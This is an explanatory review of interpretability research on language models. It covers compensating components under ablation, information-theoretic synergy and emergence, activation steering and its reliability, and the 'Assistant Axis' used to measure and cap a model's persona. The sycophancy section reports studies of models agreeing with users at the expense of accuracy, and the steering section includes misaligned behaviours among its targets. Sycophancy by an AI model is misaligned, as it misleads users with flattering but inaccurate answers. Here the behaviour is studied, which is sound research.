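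Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. In their view, the compensating parts do not switch on when something breaks. They already oppose the removed part in the intact model, in proportion to its signal, and removing the signal ends their opposition. For normal doses, between −1 and 1, they describe the contribution of such a part to the correct answer as a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

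The constant "own" is how much the part supports the answer when the signal is absent, and γ is how strongly the part is coupled to the signal. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the part contributes −0.5 in the intact model and +0.5 once the signal is gone. It looks like a backup that has switched on, although it has followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call parts with negative γ counterweights and those with positive γ relays.

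They tested the rule in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict, so this capability depends heavily on very few parts. The signal could reach 81 other small parts, mostly single neurons or single directions written by a head. Of these, 68 responded reliably, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two doses between them, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response.

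In this account, ablation reveals a coupling that already existed, just as clamping one of two masses reveals the spring between them. The GPT-2 results fit this fairly well. The backup heads that Gong and colleagues call dormant contributed 0.57 to the margin before any removal, and their response grew gradually as more of the main heads were removed. When Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads of the same circuit, seven followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

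The evidence is narrow because the main experiments concern one task and a single token of output. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the parts for their connection to words such as "true" and "lie", so counterweights may not outnumber relays in general. How the signal reaches the counterweights is also uncertain. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, and the response of the backup heads increased. But blocking only the direct input from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads barely changed those backups. Ahmad and colleagues can predict the relative strength of a coupling from how closely the two parts' weights align, but their estimate covers only the direct route.

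### Are there separate heads for kinds of sycophancy?

A disposition such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, is less sharply defined than the choice between two names. Jain and colleagues distinguish three types: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. They tested Gemma-2-9B-it on 948 situations involving social pressure, running each situation with a persona for each type and with a neutral persona. Linear probes distinguished the personas perfectly from layer 14 onwards, while a language model that read only the responses identified the right persona about 58% of the time.

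The perfect score is unsurprising, because each persona had its own prompt and the probes could detect the difference in wording. The probes still reached 96.7% without persona prompts, when the situations differed in the type of social pressure. But those situations also differed in wording, and Jain and colleagues accept that the separation may reflect regularities in the text.

The ablation results are more mixed. Jain and colleagues zeroed each of 96 attention heads across six layers. For 26 of them, this changed the output at least 1.5 times as much for the warm type as for the other two. No head was selective for either of the other types. They found a largely shared set of heads, with additional specialised heads only for the warm type, although their abstract refers to "distinct attention circuitry". The ten most important heads together accounted for only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect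 of removing a whole layer's output.

The approval-seeking type has no dedicated attention heads, but its pattern in the residual stream is the most compact of the three types. Adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift in behaviour. Many components can therefore contribute to a mode that occupies only a few directions in activation space.

Jain and colleagues also removed heads jointly, with the following results for the warm type:

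| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 9 and 3 of layer 22 | 0.018 | 0.032 | Synergistic |
| Heads 10 and 11 of layer 22 | 0.019 | 0.004 | Redundant |
| Six priority heads | 0.032 | 0.006 | Heads compensate for one another |
| Ten top heads | 0.072 | 0.070 | Approximately additive |

These numbers are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token move. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the model's scores. If two heads shift the scores equally and in the same direction, removing both doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence. The joint effect is then twice the sum of the single effects, even though neither head influences the other. If the shifts are opposite, they cancel and the joint effect is close to zero. All six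 pairs that Jain and colleagues report fall between these extremes, so none of them demonstrates an interaction. The margin in the GPT-2 experiment doesn't have this problem because it is a difference between scores, so separate contributions to it add.

The label "redundant" also fits poorly because removing head 11 alone had an effect of 0.011, nearly three times that of removing heads 10 and 11 together. If the heads were backups for each other, removing both would have a larger effect than removing one. The result looks more like two heads with opposing effects.

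### Information that parts carry only together

"Synergy" and "redundancy" have exact meanings in information theory, and these differ from the way Jain and colleagues use the words. The mutual information between two variables, I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information that two sources X₁ and X₂ carry about an outcome Y into four parts:

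I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

I(X₁; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₂

There are three equations but four unknowns, so someone has to choose a rule for one of the parts. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a common one, which sets redundancy to the smaller of the two single-source values:

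redundancy = min{I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y)}

Three cases with fair bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, show how it works:

| Sources and outcome | From X₁ | From X₂ | From both | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bits; Y is 1 if they differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two copies of one bit; Y is that bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent bits; Y is the list of both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

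The first case is exclusive-or. Neither bit alone gives any information about the outcome, but both together determine it, so all the information is synergistic. In the second case, either copy alone determines the outcome, so all the information is redundant. The third result is hard to accept because each source reveals a different half of the outcome, so one would expect two bits of unique information. The minimum rule compares only amounts, so it treats one bit about the first half and one bit about the second as the same bit.

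The same equations connect information with ablation. If damage means the information that an ideal reader loses, then losing X₁ costs the part unique to X₁ plus the synergy, and losing X₂ costs the part unique to X₂ plus the synergy. Losing both sources costs everything. The interaction defined earlier is therefore

interaction = redundancy − synergy

The difference is +1 for the two copies, because removing one does no harm and removing both causes total loss. For exclusive-or it is −1, because removing either input already causes total loss. More-than-additive damage therefore indicates redundancy, the reverse of Jain and colleagues' labels. The difference is the same under every redundancy rule, since it depends only on the three measurable quantities. In a real network the correspondence is looser, because removing one part also changes the activity of others.

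### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, used an extension of this decomposition to look for synergy in Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite. They adapted their procedure from a study of the human brain:

1. Give the model prompts of six kinds, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue, and let it generate 100 tokens for each.
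2. At each token, record one number per attention head, the norm (length) of its output. For DeepSeek, do the same for experts, which are sub-networks that the model uses selectively.
3. For every pair of heads, calculate how much their two numbers at one token reveal about the same two numbers at the next. Keep the information that is synergistic at both tokens and the information that is redundant at both.
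4. Average the results over prompts, and then over all pairs that include a given head.
5. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

In every model, heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, while those in early and late layers were mostly redundant. Randomly initialised networks did not show this pattern. In Pythia-1B, which has public training checkpoints, the pattern emerged gradually during training, so it comes from learning and not from the architecture alone.

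Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then tested whether the synergistic heads matter more for behaviour. They removed heads one after another, from most to least synergistic. In four models, this changed the next-token probabilities more than removing heads in random order. In a second experiment, they added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise affected the most synergistic quarter and least when it affected the redundant heads.

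Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, training the synergistic half gave higher mean accuracy on MATH than training a random half (by about 1.4 times the standard deviation between runs) or the redundant half (by about 5.0 times). These are large effects, though each condition had only five runs. With supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that supervised training encourages memorisation, which any part of the network can support.

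The experiments show that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but they don't show that synergy is the reason. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, unlike the comparison groups, and those layers may be important for mathematics for some other reason. A fair test would compare synergistic and redundant heads within the same layers, much as Gong and colleagues matched their control groups for depth.

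The norm also ignores the direction of a head's output. Outputs of (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have length 5, so a head that writes one for "true" and the other for "false" would appear to do the same thing in both cases. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they made this simplification and did not analyse MLP layers.

The pairwise scores miss some synergy as well. Suppose an outcome is 1 when an odd number of three independent bits are 1. No single bit or pair of bits carries any information about the outcome, but all three together determine it. A method that examines only pairs would give a score of zero. Larger groups are difficult to examine because the number of terms grows so fast that a full decomposition becomes intractable at about six sources, and a language model has hundreds of heads.

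### Should claims of emergence require synergy?

Riedl and Rosas propose information decomposition as a standard for claims about emergence in language models, groups of AI agents and teams of people and AI. A system's behaviour would count as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Unlike a jump on a benchmark, this criterion does not depend on how a test is scored. They describe three ways to test for emergence:

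- The capacity test measures the synergy that each pair of parts has about the pair's joint future, and takes the median over all pairs. It does not require anyone to propose a summary variable, but it detects only pairwise synergy.
- The unique-information test takes a proposed summary variable V, such as the average activity, and asks whether V reveals something about the system's future that the individual parts do not. It is the most rigorous of the tests, but it requires the full statistics of all the parts.
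- The practical test compares how well V predicts its own future with the sum of what the single parts reveal about that future:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part k now; V later)

A positive Ψ is enough to establish emergence under this definition, and calculating it requires no rule for redundancy. Rajpal and Goodman's self-prediction score, which stayed negative for their network of 500 units, follows the same principle. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, explain why large systems tend to fail the test. Suppose V predicts 1 bit of its own future, and each of ten parts predicts the same 0.5 bit of it. Ψ subtracts the sum over the parts, which counts that half bit ten times, so Ψ is 1 − 5 = −4 even though no single part predicts the other half bit.

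Sas and colleagues correct this by adding back information that the sum counts too many times. The first version of their correction adds n − 1 times the information common to all n parts. In the example, this adds 9 × 0.5, which brings the result to +0.5. They showed that the corrected measures detect emergence in simulated and real flocks, but did not test them on language models.

This correction again requires choosing a redundancy rule, and that choice can decide the result. Consider ten independent bits that never change, and let V be the list of all ten. V predicts 10 bits of its future and each part reveals 1 bit, so Ψ is 0, as it should be for independent parts. Under the minimum rule, however, the parts count as sharing 1 bit, so the correction adds 9 bits and the system appears strongly emergent.

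The capacity test has the same weakness. Two heads that don't affect each other and only keep their own state correspond to the third case in the table of fair bits, where the minimum rule gives one bit of synergy. Riedl and Rosas warn that the rule, which is standard for Gaussian (normally distributed) variables, may be unsuitable for others, and that in general it gives only an upper limit on redundancy. Since synergy equals redundancy minus a quantity that the data fix, the rule also gives only an upper limit on synergy, which makes it a lenient basis for claims of emergence.

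Riedl and Rosas recommend checking results with more than one rule. In their example of groups of AI agents, they used the original Williams and Beer rule as the second check. That rule also gives one bit of synergy for two unrelated bits, so agreement between the two rules offers little protection against this error. Riedl and Rosas write that the synergistic core study used the minimum rule, but the study itself, by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, gives the Williams and Beer formula. The core also does not yet satisfy the proposed criterion, because its scores are based on the heads' own future norms, not on whether the model solves a task.

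Synergy alone may not make a capability useful, even if it could be measured perfectly. In the experiment with agents, groups of ten had to propose numbers that added up to a hidden target, and were told only whether the total was too high or too low. Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, but neither alone predicted how well a group did. Riedl and Rosas interpret this to mean that agents need to share a goal and also take different roles.

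The criterion would also exclude a classic example of collective behaviour. Suppose Hopfield's network has settled into one of two stored memories. Any single neuron whose state differs between the two is enough to identify the memory, so the information is entirely redundant. This redundancy is also why the failure of a few neurons does little harm. Recall is a collective mode that one number describes, but it isn't emergent by this criterion. Before the network settles, the outcome may depend on many neurons jointly, so the same system could meet the criterion then. Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory does not specify the timescale, the parts or the outcome, and that researchers have to justify these choices in each case.

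## How is a mode steered, and how reliable is the control?

Steering changes the amount of a mode in the residual stream directly, whichever components wrote it there, whereas ablation and patching change what particular components write. This makes steering the most direct way to test whether the mode controls behaviour. For formality, subtracting a model's mean activation on casual letters from its mean activation on formal versions of the same letters gives a steering vector v. Scaling v to length 1 gives a direction u, and the dot product h · u measures how formal an activation h is.

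### Adding, projecting out and capping

The most common operation adds a multiple of the vector to the activation:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the strength, and a negative α should make the text more casual. Researchers can also project the direction out, so that no formality remains:

h ← h − (h · u) u

Capping keeps the amount of formality within a chosen range:

h ← h + (c − h · u) u

where c is the value in the range that is closest to h · u. The operations have different effects on a token with formality 3 and a token with formality 1:

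| Operation | Formality 3 becomes | Formality 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2u | 5 | 3 |
| Project out | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at 2 | 2 | 1 |

Addition keeps the difference between two tokens, projection erases it, and capping changes only the token outside the allowed range. Capping is therefore suitable for keeping a trait within normal bounds. Researchers have used it this way along the Assistant Axis, a direction that represents a model's usual persona.

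Projection has the same weakness as zero ablation, which is that zero may not be a typical value. If typical text has a formality of 2, setting every token to 0 makes the model unusually casual, so researchers may prefer to set formality to its average. Later layers can also add formality back into the residual stream, so to keep it out, researchers have to repeat the operation at each later layer.

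### Layer, tokens and strength

Most studies steer near the middle of the network. Earlier layers represent little of the text's meaning, and a change made in the last layers has little computation left to influence. The vector should also come from the layer where researchers apply it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews earlier work which found that vectors are much less effective at layers far from their source.

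Researchers can steer every token, only the last token of the prompt, or some of the tokens the model generates. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered a random share of positions in Gemma 2-2B to make its text less toxic. As the share grew, the text became more repetitive and a language model assigned it a lower probability. In a related test with emotions, the best strength tended to be higher when fewer positions were steered. Strengths from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Differences in vector length add to the problem, since a strength of 2 with a vector of length 10 has the same effect as a strength of 20 with a vector of length 1 in the same direction.

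Too little strength has no visible effect, and too much ruins the text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why with a simplified model that turns an activation directly into scores for the next token. In this model, steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor, after which the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1:

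p(α) ∝ p(0) × exp(αM)

M measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the token is in formal contexts than in casual ones. Suppose a letter can begin with one of three words:

| Strength α | "Hi" (M = 0) | "Hello" (M = 1) | "Greetings" (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the current probability-weighted average. But steering also raises that average, so the probability of "Hello" rises at first and then falls as "Greetings" becomes more likely. With a full vocabulary, a few tokens with the highest M eventually get most of the probability, whether or not they make sense in the sentence.

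The rescaling step in real transformers also makes the activation depend almost entirely on v once αv is much larger than everything else in the residual stream, so the model produces the same output for every prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted rise and fall in eleven language models. When they steered toward "joy" at extreme strength, the most probable tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

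Their theory also implies that weak steering does little damage relative to its effect. Near zero strength, the increase in loss on ordinary text is roughly proportional to the square of the strength, so halving the strength cuts the damage to about a quarter but the effect on the trait only to about half. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that steering always harms overall performance holds for the average loss of a model that already predicts its text perfectly, but steering can still improve performance on a particular task. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model became more accurate on commonsense questions and school mathematics as the strength increased, until accuracy fell at the highest setting.

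The trait itself can also fade when steering is too strong. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20 and used a language model to score the answers. Trait scores typically rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. The simplified theory does not predict this decline, because in it the total probability of words for the target concept only grows. The scores probably fell because the scoring model could not recognise the trait in garbled text. Coherence and relevance to the question fell steadily as strength increased, so the text had already lost some quality by the time the trait score peaked.

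Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the steering strength in two steps. Researchers first find the point at which the output degenerates or no longer depends on the prompt. Below that point, they pick the strength that brings out the trait most while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit.

### Why a vector works on some prompts and not on others

Even at a sensible strength, a vector may have the intended effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. Braun measured how often this happens in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each set tests one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each behaviour, Braun ran the model twice on each of 250 questions, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other answer. The steering vector was the average difference between the two activations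 at layer 13.

Braun then added the vector while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured the change in its preference for the answer that shows the behaviour. On average the preference grew, but it shrank for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. The average can grow even when many answers shift the wrong way. For example, if two thirds of the answers shift by +2 and one third by −1, the average shift is +1.

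Braun's main explanation is that the individual differences may not point the same way. Braun measured their agreement by averaging the cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector. For instance, three pairs of formal and casual letters might give the differences (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each of length 1. The steering vector is their average, (0.87, 0). The cosines are 1, 0.8 and 0.8, so the agreement is 0.87.

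Suppose instead that the differences are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.13, 0.60), the cosines are 0.22, 0.98 and 0.65, and the agreement is 0.61. The steering vector is almost at a right angle to the first pair's difference, so it would do little to make that letter more formal. It would push a new letter whose difference was (−1, 0) slightly the wrong way.

Averaging cancels whatever the differences do not share, so when all differences have length 1, the length of the steering vector equals the agreement. In Braun's data, this cancellation typically left the steering vector about half as long as the individual differences for the most steerable behaviours, and less than a quarter as long for the least steerable ones. If the differences for one behaviour are about equally long, these ratios correspond to agreements of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

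Across the 36 behaviours, steering had larger effects and pushed fewer answers the wrong way when agreement was higher. The same was true when the two groups of activations were further apart along the steering vector, measured in standard deviations. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when one direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven formats, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly best. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet the formats mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. This suggests that reliability depends more on the behaviour than on the training prompts. Successful steering also does not identify a unique mode, since two nearly perpendicular vectors can be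 about equally effective.

### Which behaviours can be steered?

Bas and Novak also found that the size of the separation between positive and negative examples did not predict success across their 50 behaviours. Its correlation with the average trait score was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero. They describe this separation as a difference between activations in one place and between trait scores in another, so it is not entirely clear what they measured.

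Bas and Novak's result does not necessarily contradict Braun's, because Braun divided the separation by the spread within each group. Depending on that spread, the same distance between two averages can mean a clear separation or a large overlap. The studies also measured success differently: Braun used the scores of single answer tokens, while Bas and Novak used ratings of free text. Agreement among the differences is a promising predictor of steering success for multiple-choice answers in one model. It still needs to be tested on free text, where people would want to control traits such as formality.

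Bas and Novak compared steering with a prompt that simply told the model to play the role. The average trait scores, out of 100, depended heavily on the kind of behaviour:

| Kind of behaviour | Steered Llama | Prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
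| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering formatting worked well for double spacing but poorly for capital letters. Bas and Novak infer that steering can strengthen a general disposition but cannot supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. However, their tests at different strengths produced a different ranking, in which stock characters and formatting reached the highest scores and personality traits peaked lower. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both analyses, so the evidence for a general divide between dispositions and knowledge is limited.

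### Can steering switch on a capability?

A vector for Marie Curie's manner does not give the model facts about her life, but a vector may still trigger a skill the model already has. In 2023 Todd and colleagues reported "function vectors", which they extracted from the outputs of a few attention heads while a model processed examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites. Adding such a vector to a prompt without examples could make the model perform the task. Braun describes a similar result by Merullo and colleagues, who found that models answer questions about capital cities partly by adding a vector in the MLP layers, and that this vector has the same effect on new inputs.

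Multi-step reasoning is a harder case. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether steering could give a base model, which has had only general pre-training, the reasoning skill of a "thinking model" trained to work through problems at length. Their method has four steps:

1. Average the thinking model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning, and train a very small sparse autoencoder on them. Its 5 to 15 latents serve as categories of reasoning, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
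2. Let both models read the thinking model's solutions and find the places where they predict different next tokens.
3. For each category, train a steering vector for the base model that makes the thinking model's token more probable at these places. Train a small network alongside to set the strength.
4. Let the base model solve new problems while the thinking model follows along. Whenever their predictions differ, the autoencoder picks a category from the thinking model's activation, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model.

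Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closed. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the results for models with 32 billion parameters were:

| How the thinking model learned to reason | Base | Steered base | Thinking | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Imitation of a stronger model | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
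| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

On three sets of mathematics problems, steering only about 5% to 12% of the tokens closed an average of about 76% of the gap for the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for models trained by imitation, but their detailed results match this figure only if the average includes the model with mixed training. The four models trained purely by imitation average about 8%.

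The directions of the vectors clearly matter. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method closed about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. Random vectors of the same size lowered accuracy below that of the unsteered base model. With the right vectors but randomly chosen categories, the method closed only 20% to 28% of the gap.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while imitation also teaches it new steps. The first conclusion has good support, because the base model carries out the steps with its own weights, and the few fixed vectors cannot contain the answers to new problems. The second has weaker support because, as they acknowledge, their training procedure may have failed to find good vectors for the models that learned by imitation.

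The experiment also does not show that the base model can reason this well by itself. A thinking model that can solve the problem chooses when to intervene and which vector to use, and these choices carry information. Fifty choices among 15 categories could in principle convey about 195 bits, far more than a typical numerical answer requires. The random controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary intervention would be enough, but they cannot rule out that some of the help comes from the information in the choices.

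The steered model therefore uses skills it already had, but in a new sequence that comes from another model. A constant push along one direction may be enough to make a letter more formal, but it could not replace the timing of these skills. In this sense, reasoning depends on several modes and on something that coordinates them.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Users can also get formal text by asking for it, and developers can fine-tune a model to produce it. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compared these approaches on 500 concepts. Heyman and Vandeputte, in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), cite it among several works in which steering struggled to outperform prompting. AxBench scores each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency, and combines the scores with a harmonic mean:

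overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.2. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a vector cannot do well by filling the text with formal words that don't address the question. However, the overall score does not measure side effects on knowledge, mathematics or safety.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) extended the comparison to 23 methods and 15 measures on two Gemma 2 models, adding tests of knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. No steering method in either model expressed the concept more strongly than the best prompting method tested without also causing more side effects on average.

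Their results for the smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, include:

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Overall gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

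LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training a small set of added weights. A-PSR, the method from *Steer Like the LLM*, learns directions that imitate what a prompt does to the activations, and adjusts their strength for each token. It had the largest gain, but it made answers much less relevant than prompting did. The simple difference of means had a small effect and damaged fluency more than any other method in the table.

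Ten of the 23 methods improved the overall score by less than 0.1, including steering along the direction of a linear probe and both ways of choosing a latent from a sparse autoencoder. This fits the earlier observation that the direction that best detects a property may be a poor one for steering.

The last column of the table compares English prompts with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The difference-of-means vector increased the concept by 0.31 in both cases, but it damaged relevance and fluency more than twice as much in the other languages. If only the concept had been measured, the vector would have appeared to work as well in those languages as in English.

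These rankings are limited, partly because the supervised fine-tuning figures cover only 13 concepts, compared with 50 for the other methods. The concepts also come from labels of sparse autoencoder latents, so the results may not apply to dispositions. Yang and colleagues weight eleven side effects equally, but some steering methods beat prompting on particular measures, so a developer who cares mainly about one side effect might choose differently. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that few studies compare steering with fine-tuning.

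*Steer Like the LLM* treats prompting as a form of steering in which the model changes its own activations. An instruction to write formally affects the activations of later tokens through attention, and the change can differ from token to token, whereas a fixed vector adds the same amount at every token. This may be why prompting does less damage, and why methods that vary the steering strength do better than those that keep it constant.

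It is also hard to predict which other traits a vector will change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects. Even a vector at a right angle to the formality vector can make text more or less formal, because the later layers are nonlinear and may mix the two.

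Steering remains attractive because it needs little compute or data and its strength can be adjusted. Adding a vector of 4,096 numbers takes almost no time compared with running the rest of the model, and 150 pairs of examples were enough to get a stable vector for most of the behaviours Braun tested. Fine-tuning requires another round of training, while a prompt takes up space in every conversation and its strength can't be adjusted directly. But steering requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial models usually lack. The more effective versions are also less efficient. A-PSR, for example, needed more examples than the difference of means to get close to its full effect.

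### How to test a claim of control

Researchers who claim that a vector controls formality should be able to report the results of five checks:

1. **New prompts.** Set some prompts aside before extracting the vector, and include new topics, formats and languages. Report how many answers became less formal, as well as the average change.
2. **A range of strengths.** Measure formality at several positive and negative strengths. Near zero it should rise steadily with α, and negative strengths should make the text more casual.
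3. **Random vectors.** Repeat the test with many random vectors of the same length as v. Yang and colleagues also include a vector made from randomly regrouped examples. Such a vector tends to be short, because its two averages are almost the same, so a fair comparison should lengthen it to match v.
4. **Quality and capabilities.** At each strength, check whether the text is coherent and answers the question, and whether the model still does well on tests unrelated to formality.
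5. **A plain request.** Ask the unsteered model to write formally, and compare both the gain in formality and the side effects.

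## Is a model's persona a mode that can be measured and held in place?

A persona is the character a model presents to its users, and it involves many more traits than formality does. Chat models normally act as a helpful assistant, but they will also play a pirate or a therapist, and in some conversations they stop acting like an assistant without being asked. If one number tracked how close a model is to its usual persona, developers could monitor it and intervene when it fell.

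### From 275 roles to one axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such a number in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their procedure has five steps:

1. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, draw up 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive, and write five instructions for playing each one.
2. Have each model answer the same 240 questions under every instruction, which gives 1,200 responses per role. One question asks how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Collect another set of answers from the model as itself.
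3. Let a second language model judge whether each response plays the role fully, partly (while still identifying as an AI) or not at all.
4. For each role, average the middle layer's residual stream over all tokens of the fully played responses, and separately over those of the partly played ones. Averages based on fewer than ten responses are dropped, which leaves 377 to 463 role vectors per model.
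5. Apply principal component analysis to the role vectors.

Four components captured 70% of the variance between roles in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. On the first component, roles such as bard, ghost and trickster are at one end, and evaluator, analyst and consultant are at the other. The roles' positions on it correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models. When each component is scaled so that its two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default assistant is 0.03 from the consultant end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine.

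The later components are less consistent. On the second, Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.89, but neither reaches 0.61 with Gemma, and Gemma's third component has almost nothing in common with theirs. Even the first is not guaranteed. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier relative of one of the three models, it did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend a difference of means, which they call the Assistant Axis:

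Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean of the fully played role vectors

In the three main models, this axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer. The two directions are therefore less than 45 degrees apart, so they overlap strongly but are not interchangeable.

Averaging also hides variation among single responses and makes the space of personas look simpler. Every role answered the same questions, so the averages lose most of the variation that depends on the question. In 18,777 responses to ordinary chat messages, the persona components together explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues suspect that the rest reflects the content and syntax of the responses. The components also depend on the list of roles, so a list with fewer roles like ghost and bard might have a different main direction.

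### A persona or a style of writing?

Much of this structure seems to come from pre-training. When Lu and colleagues fed the chat model's role-play to the base version of Gemma, the first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. The base model evidently distinguishes the characters in texts it reads, but it might not adopt them itself. In a more direct test, the researchers steered base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer religious ones. The direction may therefore have represented helpful human professionals before post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) linked it to being an AI.

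However, a bard and a consultant also write different kinds of text, so the axis may partly measure genre. *Many Are My Names* (2026) supports this with evidence from sparse autoencoders: latents that push a model from assistant answers towards storytelling also moved its activations towards role-play along a similar axis. The paper suggests that the model may use some of the same mechanisms for both distinctions, and it treats its axis as a measuring scale rather than the only correct persona direction.

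The axis is easy to reproduce. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction in Qwen3-32B with only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the similarity between two of their own runs (0.969). The axis therefore passes the detection test in English, although the smaller sample came from the same lists of roles and questions.

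The English axis holds up less well in other languages. Across 30 languages, the cosine similarity between each language's axis and the English one averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. It was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Random variation cannot explain all of this, because the axes from two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. Poor translation and weak role-play may explain part of it. A language model translated all the prompts without human checks, and the model being studied played its role fully in only 38% of responses in low-resource languages, compared with 82% in high-resource ones. The languages seem to have related directions rather than a single shared one.

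### Drift in conversations

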